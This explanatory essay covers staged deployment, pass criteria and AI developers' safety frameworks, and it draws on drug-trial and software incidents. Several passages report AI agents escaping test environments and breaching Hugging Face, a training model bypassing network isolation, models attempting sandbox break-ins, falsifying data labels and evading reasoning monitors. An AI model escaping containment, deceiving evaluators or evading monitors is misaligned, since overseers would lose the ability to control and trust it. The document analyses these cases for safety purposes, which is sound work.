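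Some harms take years to appear, and nobody can hold every system back that long. The operator can still expand deployment in reversible steps and keep monitoring the first group of users, who have used the system longest. If a harm appears only after a year of use, it will probably affect this group first, provided they resemble later users.

### TGN1412 and CrowdStrike

On 13 March 2006, eight healthy men took part in the first human trial of TGN1412, an antibody meant to treat leukaemia and autoimmune diseases, at Northwick Park Hospital in London. Six received the drug and two received a placebo. The dose was 1/500 of one that monkeys had tolerated, and the researchers planned to give higher doses only to later groups.

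The staff dosed the men about ten minutes apart. The six who received the drug each had a violent immune reaction within ninety minutes of their dose, and within a day they were all critically ill with failing organs. They survived, though one lost parts of his fingers and toes.

The trial had stages, but each man was dosed before a reaction in the previous man had time to appear, so the first stage in effect exposed six people. Waiting a few hours after the first active dose would probably have limited the injuries to one man. One man would have been enough to reveal the danger, because the drug harmed everyone who received it. Later that year, an expert group appointed by the British government recommended dosing one person first in trials of this kind and observing them before continuing, and this became standard practice.

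CrowdStrike, an American company whose software protects companies' computers against intruders, skipped the first stage. It frequently sends out small files that describe new kinds of attack, and on 19 July 2024 it sent a faulty one to customers all over the world at once. Windows computers that received the file crashed, and many crashed again whenever they restarted. Microsoft estimated that the fault affected 8.5 million machines. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals and banks lost the use of their systems.

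CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty file after 78 minutes, but computers that could no longer start couldn't download a correction, so technicians had to repair many of them by hand. The company already let customers delay new versions of the software itself, but small files like this one bypassed that delay because they were urgent. An automatic check should have caught the error but failed because the check was also faulty.

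CrowdStrike had a fair reason to move quickly, since a customer who waits a week for news of an attack may be attacked in the meantime. But this fault showed within minutes on almost any machine that received the file, so running it on a few thousand computers for an hour would have revealed the problem. Afterwards CrowdStrike began sending such files to a small group first and then to larger and larger groups of customers, while watching for crashes. It also strengthened its checks and gave customers more control over when they receive the files.

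### Where the irreversible steps lie

CrowdStrike could withdraw its file but could not undo the crashes the file had caused. When dividing a deployment, it helps to put a gate directly before any step that the operator could do very little to undo a week later. Publishing a model's weights is the clearest example. A less obvious one is a shop dismissing its clerks after a program's good first month. The program hasn't changed, but the shop no longer has the staff to go back to working without it.

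A million sessions without incident on a hosted service are evidence about the model together with its safeguards, not about the weights alone. The company's monitoring and blocking don't come with the weights, and anyone who downloads them can retrain the model to stop refusing harmful requests. Before publishing the weights, the developer needs to know what the model can do after someone has tried hard to make it harmful, as the Middlebury group did with GPT-2, and a longer hosted stage won't show this.

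OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) draws a similar line when it chooses which dangers to prepare for in advance. A risk qualifies if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with existing technology, and "instantaneous or irremediable". Staged rollouts are worst at handling harms that meet the last condition, because these harms happen too fast for anyone to pull the system back or cannot be repaired. Slower harms need long observation, which a developer that concentrates on sudden harms has to arrange separately. The same update removed persuasion from the framework and left it to usage rules and misuse investigations.

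### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left the environment they had permission to use and breached Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models. The harm came from the test, before OpenAI had decided anything about releasing the agents.

Developers often test a model in a more dangerous condition than the one they release it in, because they have to switch off its safeguards to find out what it could do for an attacker. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reports that OpenAI had turned off the safeguards used on its public product for testing when the breach happened. Based on later tests, OpenAI believes those safeguards would have prevented it. If so, the same agents would have been safer in public use than they were during the test.

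OpenAI then built decoy tests from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that had gone wrong. In each test, an agent could either work on its task or try to break into the security systems around it. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, tried to break in in 56% of the tests where it was instructed to develop exploits and had no production safeguards. GPT-6 Astra, which had played no part in the incident, never tried. A laboratory that runs thousands of such tests on a model like Sol should expect constant break-in attempts, and a single weak point is enough for one to succeed.

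The first stage of a deployment thus begins when the developer first runs the model. Like any other stage, a test needs limits on what the system can reach, how long it runs and how many copies run together, and somebody has to be able to stop it. According to Infosecurity Magazine, OpenAI concluded in August that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. A developer can therefore make a test more dangerous just by running it on a more capable model.

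How often this happens is disputed. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and that the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face breach one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". The claim is an accusation in a lawsuit, and the 80 incidents may include much smaller events.

### OpenAI's three stages

OpenAI paused some of its training after the breach, and on 18 November 2026 it published a scheme that divides a model's whole life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. The company doesn't expect any single protection to be enough at any stage, and it relies on different ones as the model moves from one stage to the next.

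| Stage | What the model does | Protections that carry the most weight |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Trains and works in sandboxes, closed computing environments without live internet access | Sandboxing and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Does practical work for OpenAI's staff | Alignment, system-level controls and real-time monitoring |
| External deployment | Works for people and organisations outside | Alignment and system-level controls, with monitoring and safeguards against misuse |

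During research, OpenAI doesn't yet know whether the model will respect its limits, so it tries to make misbehaviour harmless. A sandbox restricts the model's privileges, a virtual machine separates its work from the physical computer, and another barrier cuts the whole cluster of machines off from the internet. Teams of OpenAI's strongest models keep trying to get out, or to contact agents they should not be able to reach, so the company can find weak points first. IT之家, a Chinese technology news site, reports that on 20 September a model in training still got past the network isolation and gained limited internet access. The company had already strengthened its containment once by then.

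Internal deployment removes much of that containment. According to IT之家, employees can let a model use more of the internet, the messaging service Slack, the company's code and its internal infrastructure. OpenAI now watches mainly for models that evade security restrictions or send confidential data to unauthorized destinations. It also monitors every internal deployment in which a model uses tools.

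Internal deployment adds few users compared with a public release, but it may expand the model's permissions more than any other stage, because the model can now work on the systems that OpenAI uses to build and test its successors. The system card for GPT-6.2, the safety document that OpenAI published with that model in November, warns that a model could alter evaluation results or mislead researchers about experiments, as quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Such work might look ordinary and do no harm at the time, yet weaken the safety measures for later models. A few weeks of internal use without an incident would therefore be poor evidence against this danger.

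OpenAI evaluates both the model and the safeguards at each stage, and the model must pass a safety review before it advances. Reviewers judge whether the combined protections are sufficient for what the model can do and what it will be able to access at the next stage. The review before internal deployment is the hardest, because until then the sandbox protects the company if the model's alignment is worse than it seems, and afterwards much depends on the alignment itself.

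Monitoring has to cover part of that gap, and it works only if the monitors can tell what a model is trying to do, a property OpenAI calls monitorability. For example, a model that intends to cheat is easier to catch if it says so in its reasoning. The GPT-6.2 system card reports that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading the monitoring of its reasoning in some tests. thezvi expects this kind of monitoring to lose most of its value where it matters, although he grants that monitors which see both reasoning and actions could still catch particular escape attempts. If he is right, the later stages depend on a safeguard that is getting weaker, and OpenAI would need either stronger evidence of alignment or narrower permissions before moving a model to the next stage.

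How much exposure a stage involves also depends on the speed of the response. In August OpenAI described a monitoring system designed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. It has since built Control Room, a central system that can halt further output from research work within 35 seconds of an order to stop, without relying on each experiment having its own off switch. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) lists Control Room among the measures OpenAI took before widening GPT-6.2 Astra's internal use, along with an evaluation of the model's behaviour and better isolation of its research environments. If a person has to see the alert before giving the order, most of the delay now comes before the order, and an agent can do a great deal in half an hour.

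### Access tiers

A developer can stage external deployment with access tiers, which give different groups different versions of a system or different permissions within it. eNCA's *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that OpenAI first offered the model to select customers in September 2026. OpenAI restricted the model's advanced cybersecurity functions further, planning to give them first to a small group of testers and then to members of Daybreak Blue, a programme for people who defend computer systems.

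The ordinary version of Astra came with stricter limits because OpenAI had rated the model Critical for cybersecurity. When OpenAI tested attempts to trick Astra into giving forbidden cyber assistance, it refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other safeguards, such as programs that screen conversations, have to catch the remaining 8.5%. Astra also refuses more kinds of requests from accounts that look risky.

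OpenAI acknowledged, according to Axios, that these limits would also block some legitimate work by agencies and businesses trying to fix their own security weaknesses. The safeguards could also interrupt tasks unrelated to security. ChatGPT users might have to review a flagged action before the model continued, while for customers who connect their own software to the model, the task would stop. Tiers reduce this disruption by letting some defenders work with fewer restrictions while the public version keeps tighter limits.

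A stage limited to trusted testers gives little evidence about malicious use after a public release, because the developer vets the testers. Suppose one member of the public in 1,000 would use the model to attack someone. A random sample of 500 people would include at least one such person 39% of the time, but a developer that vets 500 professionals is trying to include none. If they report no misuse, that is mostly a result of the vetting. The testers can still show whether the model is useful, makes dangerous mistakes and stays within its instructions. To learn about malicious users, the developer has to rely on people who attack the safeguards on purpose, and on close monitoring when it widens access.

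A new model also does not have to start at the tier its predecessor reached. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra to paying ChatGPT users in November 2026. In an internal test on recently disclosed browser flaws, the model could run code of its choosing on the target in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI tightened the default limits in response, and Infobae reports that the company accepts that the new models are less useful than GPT-6 Astra even for permitted security work. At launch, OpenAI planned to offer fewer refusals of cybersecurity requests only to Daybreak Red, a smaller group that needs separate approval. That approval covers only a particular field and use, and monitoring continues.

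## Setting the pass criteria before the test

When the health service's pilot ends, somebody has to decide whether the results are good enough to launch the dosing program everywhere. The earlier calculation, with 100 to gain and 2,000 to lose, found that launching breaks even at a 4.8% chance of danger. In general, let B be the benefit of advancing a safe system, L the loss from advancing a dangerous one, and p the chance that the system is dangerous. Advancing is worth (1 − p)B − pL on average, which is positive when p is below B/(B + L), so that fraction is the pass mark.

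If a dangerous program would do 20,000 of harm, the pass mark falls to 0.5%. A clean pilot lowers the chance of danger from 5% to about 1%, which would be low enough only for the smaller loss. The service would then need a second clean pilot, which would lower the chance to about 0.2% if a second pilot can catch 80% of the dangers the first misses.

B and L must describe the step the service is deciding on. The pilot plan gains 95 if the program is safe and loses only 425 on average if it is dangerous, so the mark for entering the pilot is 95/520, the 18% given earlier. A program with a 10% chance of danger may enter the pilot but may not skip it.

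The 4.8% threshold was calculated as if the only alternative to launching were giving up. If the service can run another useful pilot, it should launch straight away only below the 0.3% threshold from the earlier calculation. It should use 4.8% when no further test is worth running.

### False passes and false alarms

The doctors count errors, so the service has to turn its pass mark into a number of errors. The example has so far assumed that a safe program never causes an alarm. Suppose instead that a safe program makes an average of 3 serious dosing errors in a month's pilot, because some patients' records contain mistakes, and a dangerous one averages 9. The counts vary by chance, so some safe programs will make 6 errors and some dangerous ones only 4.

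The table shows the results for different limits when 5% of programs are dangerous. The average loss includes 100 for each safe program permanently held back and the full harm for each dangerous one let through.

| Most errors allowed | Safe programs held back | Dangerous programs let through | Average loss if danger costs 2,000 | Average loss if danger costs 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 58% | 0.6% | 55 | 61 |
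| 3 | 35% | 2% | 36 | 55 |
| 4 | 18% | 5% | 23 | 73 |
| 5 | 8% | 12% | 20 | 124 |
| 6 | 3% | 21% | 24 | 210 |

The best limit is five errors with the smaller loss and three with the larger one. A limit of three holds back about a third of all safe programs, which is justified only because the possible harm is so great. Lowering the limit lets through fewer dangerous programs but holds back more safe ones, while collecting more evidence reduces both kinds of mistake. If the pilot ran for two months with a limit of ten errors, the service would hold back 4% of safe programs and let through 3% of dangerous ones.

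The service should write down its limit before the pilot starts. If it intended a limit of five but raises it to seven because the count came out at seven, a dangerous program's chance of passing rises from 12% to 32%.

Drug regulators face the same choice. Approving a useless drug exposes patients to side effects for no benefit, while rejecting a good one leaves them with the disease. The conventional standard for a drug trial gives a useless drug a 2.5% chance of passing, whatever disease it is meant to treat. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2019), Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat calculated how strict the American regulator should be for 25 of the most lethal diseases. They estimated the harm from each kind of mistake using data on the death and disability each disease causes.

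For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly and has few good treatments, they found that a useless drug should have a 24% to 28% chance of passing. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, the figure was 1.2% to 1.5%. By these figures, the usual 2.5% is much too strict for pancreatic cancer and somewhat too lenient for prostate cancer.

These figures are rates of false passes, like those in the table's third column, and they don't give the chance that an approved drug is useless. If half of all candidate drugs work, and trials pass 90% of those and a quarter of the useless ones, about 22% of approved drugs are useless. A looser standard could also encourage companies to put forward weaker drugs, which would raise that share.

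The same reasoning counts against setting a single pass mark for every use of an AI model. Letting vetted defenders use a model's hacking skills brings more benefit per user and less risk than letting the public use them, so the two decisions need different pass marks.

### The burden of proof

Suppose the online shop's clerks check 60 sessions and find no forbidden refunds. The program passes if the rule is to advance unless somebody finds a fault. It doesn't pass if the shop must first rule out a fault that occurs in one session in 100, because a program with that fault would get through 60 sessions cleanly 55% of the time. A short or careless test helps the developer when the rule requires proof of danger, whereas requiring proof of safety gives the developer a reason to test well.

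The better rule depends on the stakes. When the possible loss is many times the benefit, even a small remaining doubt justifies holding the system back, so the developer should have to show that it is safe. For a new button colour on a website, it is reasonable to go ahead until someone finds a problem.

OpenAI is cautious when it assesses what a model can do. In May 2026 it published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union (OpenAI, 2026). According to the framework, the company has treated models as over a capability threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they were. It also treats the result of any single round of capability testing as a lower bound, since users may later find ways to get more out of the model.

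### A third verdict

A gate needs a verdict of "inconclusive" for when the evidence is too thin to tell a good system from a bad one. Bhardwaj (2026) proposes this in *AgentAssay* for AI agents, which can behave differently each time they do the same task. In one of his examples, an agent sends 93% of customers' requests to the right department on Monday and only 71% on Wednesday, after its supplier has changed the underlying model. A single run can succeed or fail by luck, so Bhardwaj bases the verdict on many runs and on the range of success rates that fit the results.

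For example, suppose a shop requires its agent to succeed at least 90% of the time. The agent succeeds in 46 of 50 runs, or 92%, but that result is consistent with true success rates from about 81% to 97%. Because this range includes rates above and below 90%, the test is inconclusive. With 460 successes in 500 runs, the range is 89% to 94%, which is still inconclusive. With 920 in 1,000, the whole range is above 90%, so the agent passes.

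Running enough tests can be expensive. Bhardwaj estimates that detecting a ten-point drop in the success rate takes about 100 runs for each kind of task. At $5 to $15 a run, one check of 50 kinds of task would cost $25,000 to $75,000. The sequential test, an old statistical method, reduces the cost by updating the evidence after every run and stopping as soon as it crosses a pass or fail limit set beforehand. In Bhardwaj's experiments this cut the number of runs by 78%, though he works alone and tested only three kinds of agent.

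In decision theory, a result is inconclusive when another test is worth its cost. For the health service, with another pilot available, the inconclusive range is 0.3% to 18%. The 1% that remains after one clean pilot falls in this range, which is why a second pilot was worth running in the earlier calculation and a third was not.

If the verdict is inconclusive, the system should stay at its present exposure and undergo a specific test, whose size, deadline and pass mark the service has already chosen. The service also needs to say what happens if that test is inconclusive too. Otherwise it may hold back a safe system indefinitely, or the developer may wait until everyone is tired of the question and then launch. If the test itself is flawed, for instance because the answers were in the model's training data, running it for longer won't help and the service needs a different test.

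### Whether a good score can offset a bad one

A gate usually has several criteria, and the people in charge have to decide in advance whether strength on one can make up for weakness on another.

A stronger safeguard can make up for a weaker one when both block the same route to harm. If a model refuses 90% of harmful requests and a separate program catches 90% of the rest, 1% get through. The result is the same if the model refuses only 80% but the program catches 95% of the rest. This calculation assumes that the safeguards fail independently. If the same trick defeats both, as many as 10% could get through in the first case, so the developer has to test the safeguards together before it can count one as making up for the other.

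It is harder to offset a bad score with a good one when the two cover separate routes to harm. Suppose a system has a 6% chance of causing a disaster by acting on its own, and its total risk must be below 4.8% to pass. The system would fail even if criminals could never misuse it. Averaging the scores would hide this, since 100 on misuse and 40 on unauthorised actions gives a respectable 70.

The formula lets usefulness offset danger. If the benefit of the dosing program doubled to 200, the pass mark would rise to 9%. This is fair when the people who benefit are also the ones at risk. If the risk falls on people who don't benefit, a risk limit that stays fixed however large the benefit would protect them.

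OpenAI's criteria mostly follow this pattern. Its Preparedness Framework sets two conditions for the Critical level in cybersecurity, and a model that meets either one reaches that level, however weak it is on the other. The company plans separate safeguards against malicious users and against a model that acts harmfully by itself. Within each plan, it judges the safeguards together.

### How AI developers word their criteria

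The Preparedness Framework contains two kinds of pass criteria, the first of which concerns what a model can do. OpenAI runs automated tests and sets in advance the scores that would indicate the model may have reached a threshold. An internal Safety Advisory Group then decides that the model has reached the threshold, that it has not, or that experts need to investigate further. The scores alone do not determine this decision, because the group makes a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence.

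The other kind concerns the safeguards. A model at the High or Critical level may go ahead only if its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely hurt, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It doesn't say what probability of such harm it would accept, so outsiders can't calculate a pass mark. If releasing a model a few months earlier were worth $1 billion to the world and the harm came to $200 billion, the highest acceptable probability would be about 0.5%. The governance framework covers much smaller disasters, starting at 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage, and requires the remaining risk to be "within acceptable levels". A probability that is acceptable for the smaller disaster could be far too high for the larger one.

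When it updated the framework in April 2025, OpenAI claimed to have set stronger requirements for what "sufficiently minimize" means in practice. It has to list the ways the harm could happen, match safeguards to each, choose a measure of how well each safeguard works, and set a threshold for it. This is close to a proper pass criterion, but OpenAI sets the thresholds case by case and the framework contains no general figure. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* found the new version clearer than the old one but not much of a commitment, because its sections on safeguards don't specify how sure OpenAI has to be.

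Meta also separates the model's abilities from its safeguards. In version 2 of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, a model reaches the High level if releasing it could "substantially contribute" to one of the company's catastrophe scenarios. Meta may release such a model only after defining, putting in place and validating safeguards that reduce the risk to the level of a "moderate or lower" model, one that could not substantially contribute to any scenario. At the Critical level, Meta may continue development only if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels". Decision-makers can approve a model, require better safeguards or ask for more testing, which amounts to a third verdict.

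Some of Meta's scenarios are easier to measure. In one, a model finds and exploits flaws in popular software that would take expert teams at least a month to find, and does so for "significantly less" money or time than would otherwise be possible. Testers can time experts and price the model's work, but they still have to judge how much less is significant.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) grades the policies of twelve developers, so it can be used to compare Anthropic's wording with Google DeepMind's. It uses the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, which the company replaced in February 2026. That version required safeguards at its third AI Safety Level to make it "highly unlikely" that attackers with realistic resources would consistently get seriously dangerous help. Anthropic had not yet defined the equivalent requirement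 for the fourth level.

Google DeepMind ties its Critical Capability Levels to a "heightened risk of severe harm" but defines neither "heightened risk" nor "severe harm". It is more exact about the theft of models, and matches its capability levels to security levels defined by the research institute RAND. For models that might act against their developers' wishes, it calls its levels exploratory and gives no criterion for accepting the risk.

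| Developer | What safeguards must achieve | A more measurable criterion |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "Sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | The Critical level for AI research: a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |
| Anthropic (2025 version) | Make it "highly unlikely" that attackers consistently get seriously dangerous help | Tests at fixed intervals of time and after set increases in computing power |
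| Google DeepMind | No explicit standard for accepting the risk of misaligned models | RAND security levels matched to capabilities |
| Meta | Reduce the risk to that of a "moderate or lower" model | Finding software flaws that would take expert teams a month or more |

The more measurable criteria determine when a developer has to test or add protection, but whether that protection is good enough is still a matter of judgement. This is defensible, because a number tied to a particular test can become useless once models master the test, and a developer can aim for the number without reducing the danger. But a developer could publish a number for each release and explain why it chose that test, as drug companies do when they register the main outcome of a trial before it starts.

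Some of the criteria also depend on competitors. OpenAI may lower its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. Before doing so, it must confirm the release, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it, and remain more protective than the competitor. Anthropic's 2025 version had a similar clause. A smaller L and a looser mark make some sense if criminals can already get the same help elsewhere, because one more source then adds less harm. But if every developer reasons this way, the total risk can keep growing even though each release looks nearly harmless. Stelling and colleagues object that such clauses tie safety to what the industry does instead of to a fixed level of risk.

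### Grading the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a group that rates developers' risk management, marked each policy on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the company's decisions, and each area has equal weight. A policy that didn't mention a practice scored 0% for it, and an exemplary commitment scored 100%. Vague promises such as "we may consider" scored less than firm ones. One researcher marked the first three areas, another marked the fourth, and two more checked the marks for consistency.

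Anthropic scored highest overall with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A developer that combined the best practices from all twelve policies would have scored 54%, so most could improve a great deal by adopting existing practices.

The policies scored lowest on the parts needed to set a pass mark. None defined acceptable risk as a combination of probability and severity. No policy scored above 10% on that criterion or on setting measurable thresholds for safeguards against misuse, such as requiring that attempts to trick the model succeed less than 1% of the time.

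To score the no-go decision, the researchers looked for a clear policy of halting development when safeguards fall short. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI scored highest, with 50% each, and the other eight companies scored 25% or less. OpenAI promised to halt further development at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards, but did not say when it would withdraw a model already in use. xAI said only that it "may" temporarily shut a system down.

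These scores measure written promises. A careful company with a short policy would score badly, and a company could score well by setting a clear threshold that is far too high. SaferAI also helped write the policy of G42, an Emirati company that came third. The ranking also depends on what the rater counts. Meta scored 21% here and Google DeepMind 20%, while AI Lab Watch, which also considers the companies' other safety work, gave them 5% and 20%. Anyone can check the finding about missing numbers by reading the policies, so it is more reliable than the ranking.

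### Astra reaches the Critical level

OpenAI first had to apply its Critical criteria in cybersecurity to Astra. A model can meet them either by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without help, or by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

In early August 2026, a few days of internal tests showed a large improvement in Astra's hacking abilities. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said that the company could not rule out the Critical level. Although the result was inconclusive, OpenAI acted as though the danger were real. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and began monitoring everything Astra did as an agent, including during training and tests.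 It also planned tests with government agencies and outside safety organisations. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards.

Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI is supposed to halt further development at the Critical level, not just slow it, until it has specified standards for safeguards and security controls that would be adequate. Work that met the new requirements continued, which complied with the rule only if those requirements counted as those standards. OpenAI had also written in the framework that it expected to update the document before any model became Critical. On 18 August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was still rewriting the framework and that the new monitoring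 added about 20% to its computing costs. On the same day, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* still described the evidence about Astra as preliminary.

OpenAI resolved the uncertainty with better tests. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen some of the answers in training. It built a new version of the test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs code from websites in the Chrome browser. Astra did far better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had known about.

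Experts then had Astra attack a well-protected browser and operating system. It built an attack that escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user's account full control. On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level. OpenAI's published examples cover only a few systems, so deciding that Astra could do this to "many" took some judgement, but wrongly deciding that it could would lead to more protection.

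The company then specified that the safeguards had to stop malicious people from using Astra to attack well-protected systems, and had to detect and contain harmful actions that Astra took without authorisation, both during development and after release. To address misuse, OpenAI relied on the refusals, screening programs and access tiers described earlier, and on later investigation of suspicious activity. It relied on alignment to address unauthorised actions, along with monitors that read the model's reasoning and can stop its work.

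One of the alignment tests had a clear pass criterion. An automatic reviewer refused an action the model tried to take. The model passed if it stopped or looked for a safer way, and failed if it retried a similar command or exploited a weak setting to get around the reviewer. Astra never tried to get around the reviewer.

The main result on misuse, Astra's 91.5% refusal rate, is harder to interpret. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting past the refusals, an attacker who tried ten times would get through at least once 59% of the time. Whether that is acceptable depends on how many attempts the other safeguards allow and how much harm one success can do, so a useful pass mark would have to take all three into account: the refusal rate, the number of attempts and the potential harm.

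OpenAI judged that Astra's safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm for release, while the company's own testers were still running a new round of attacks on them. In the announcement, OpenAI didn't specify what refusal rate would have been too low, so outsiders can't tell whether 85% would have stopped the release. In November, OpenAI cited GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model it had held back to allow more time to meet its safety standards. Outsiders therefore know only that the pass mark lies somewhere between OpenAI's conclusions about the two models.

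## What passing a gate shows

Suppose the online shop tests its refund program on 300 complaints and finds no forbidden refunds. The program may still pay them. If it pays a forbidden refund on one in every 100 complaints on average, the chance of finding none in 300 is 0.99^300, or about 5%. That chance is even smaller at higher failure rates, so statisticians would say the shop has ruled out rates above 1% with 95% confidence.

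A shortcut for this calculation is to take about 3/n as the highest failure rate that still fits n trials without a failure. If a system fails at rate p, the chance of n clean trials is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, the chance falls to 5% when np reaches 3. The 3/n rule is the earlier rule for the size of a pilot, solved for the rate instead of the number of sessions.

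| Clean trials | Highest failure rate that still fits | Forbidden refunds a week at that rate, with 100,000 customers |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

One failure raises the 3 to about 4.7, and two raise it to 6.3. A shop that found one forbidden refund in 300 complaints could rule out only rates above 1.6%.

After a clean run, the probability that the program is good still depends on how common bad programs were to begin with, so the 95% is not that probability. Suppose the shop knows that nine in ten programs of this type pay a forbidden refund once in 100 complaints, and that the tenth never does. After 300 clean complaints, there is still a 31% chance that the shop has a bad program.

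A short test can also exaggerate the difference between two systems. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, gave two OpenAI models a simulated research task that involved labelling data. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol falsified labels in 36 of 100 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 17 of 10,000. If Apollo had run Astra only 100 times, it would have had an 84% chance of seeing no falsified labels, and readers might have concluded that Astra never falsified them.

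### Systems that must almost never fail

Aviation regulators expect a failure that would destroy an airliner to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. By the 3/n rule, showing this through tests alone would take three billion hours without a failure. That is about 340,000 years of nonstop running for one machine, or 340 years for a thousand.

Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA made this argument in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They also examined a popular way around it, in which several teams write the same program separately and the versions vote on each decision. If two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours, and their failures are unrelated, both will fail in the same hour only once in ten billion hours. But separate teams may make mistakes on the same difficult cases. To confirm that the failures are unrelated,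 engineers would have to measure how often both versions fail together, which takes as much testing as before.

In the same year, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini expressed this limit as a probability in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. If the only evidence about a system is that it has run for some time without failing, the chance that it will run equally long again without failing is about one half. For the shop, if every failure rate seemed equally likely at the start, the chance that the next 300 complaints are clean like the first 300 is 301/601.

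Self-driving cars face the same problem at a lower standard of safety. American drivers cause about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, an American research institute, calculated that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they are as safe. That would take a fleet of 100 cars about 12.5 years at 25 miles an hour around the clock. By then the manufacturer would have changed the software many times, so the early miles would come from versions no longer in use.

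Airliners are nevertheless very safe, and engineers were confident of this before the aircraft had flown a billion hours, mostly because of how they were developed. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, point out that an aircraft is safe to use because engineers made decisions throughout its development that reduce the chance of harm, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". A test such as firing birds at an engine is one part of a long argument that the aircraft is safe. They criticise the safety cases proposed for advanced AI because these mostly come after development and amount to the claim that the developer looked for problems and found none. In their view, a safety case should start before training, with choices such as what data to leave out, and continue until the developer retires the model.

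AI developers will find this advice hard to follow in full. Nobody can yet calculate from a model's training how it will act in a new situation, the way an engineer can calculate the load at which a turbine blade breaks. Developers therefore rely on tests more than aircraft makers do, even though tests support less than any other part of the argument.

### Passing several gates

Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability on new evidence, gives the chance that a program is dangerous after it has passed the gate. Of 10,000 dosing programs like the health service's, 5% are dangerous, as before, which makes 500 dangerous and 9,500 safe. The gate catches 80% of the dangerous programs, but this time it also raises a false alarm on 10% of the safe ones. It lets through 100 dangerous programs and 8,550 safe ones, so a program that has passed is dangerous with probability 100/8,650, or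 about 1.16%.

A second gate of the same quality, with errors independent of the first gate's, leaves 20 dangerous programs and 7,695 safe ones. A program that passes both gates has a 0.26% chance of being dangerous, and a third such gate lowers that to 0.06%.

Now suppose that 15% of dangerous programs have a fault that no gate can detect. For example, the fault might affect only pregnant women, and every pilot might exclude them. Each gate still catches 80% of dangerous programs when it comes first, because it catches 94% of those without such a fault. The results after one gate are therefore the same as before, but the results after more than one are very different.

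| Gates passed | Safe programs left | Dangerous programs left, unrelated mistakes | Chance of danger | Dangerous programs left, 15% undetectable | Chance of danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8,550 | 100 | 1.16% | 100 | 1.16% |
| 2 | 7,695 | 20 | 0.26% | 76 | 0.98% |
| 3 | 6,926 | 4 | 0.06% | 75 | 1.07% |

With undetectable faults, the third gate slightly raises the share of dangerous programs among those that remain, because it removes about 770 safe programs and only one or two dangerous ones. These figures assume that no program returns after failing a gate.

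If a dangerous program would do 20,000 of harm, the pass mark is a 0.5% chance of danger. A program meets it after two gates if the gates' mistakes are unrelated, but no number of gates is enough if 15% of dangerous programs are undetectable. Even gates that never raised a false alarm would leave the chance of danger at 0.78%, because the 75 undetectable programs would remain. Two gates are enough only if fewer than about 5.5% of dangerous programs can evade both.

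A pass is evidence of safety only if safe systems pass more often than dangerous ones. At the third gate in this example, a safe program passes 90% of the time and a dangerous program that got through the earlier gates passes 98% of the time, so a pass is weak evidence of danger. A different gate, such as a closely watched trial with pregnant women, would help much more.

The service can find out which column applies to it by planting faults. It runs programs it knows to be dangerous through the first gate, then sends the ones that gate misses to the second. If the gates make unrelated mistakes, the second will catch 80% of these programs. If 15% of dangerous programs are undetectable, it will catch only 24%. This test works only for the kinds of fault that somebody has thought to plant.

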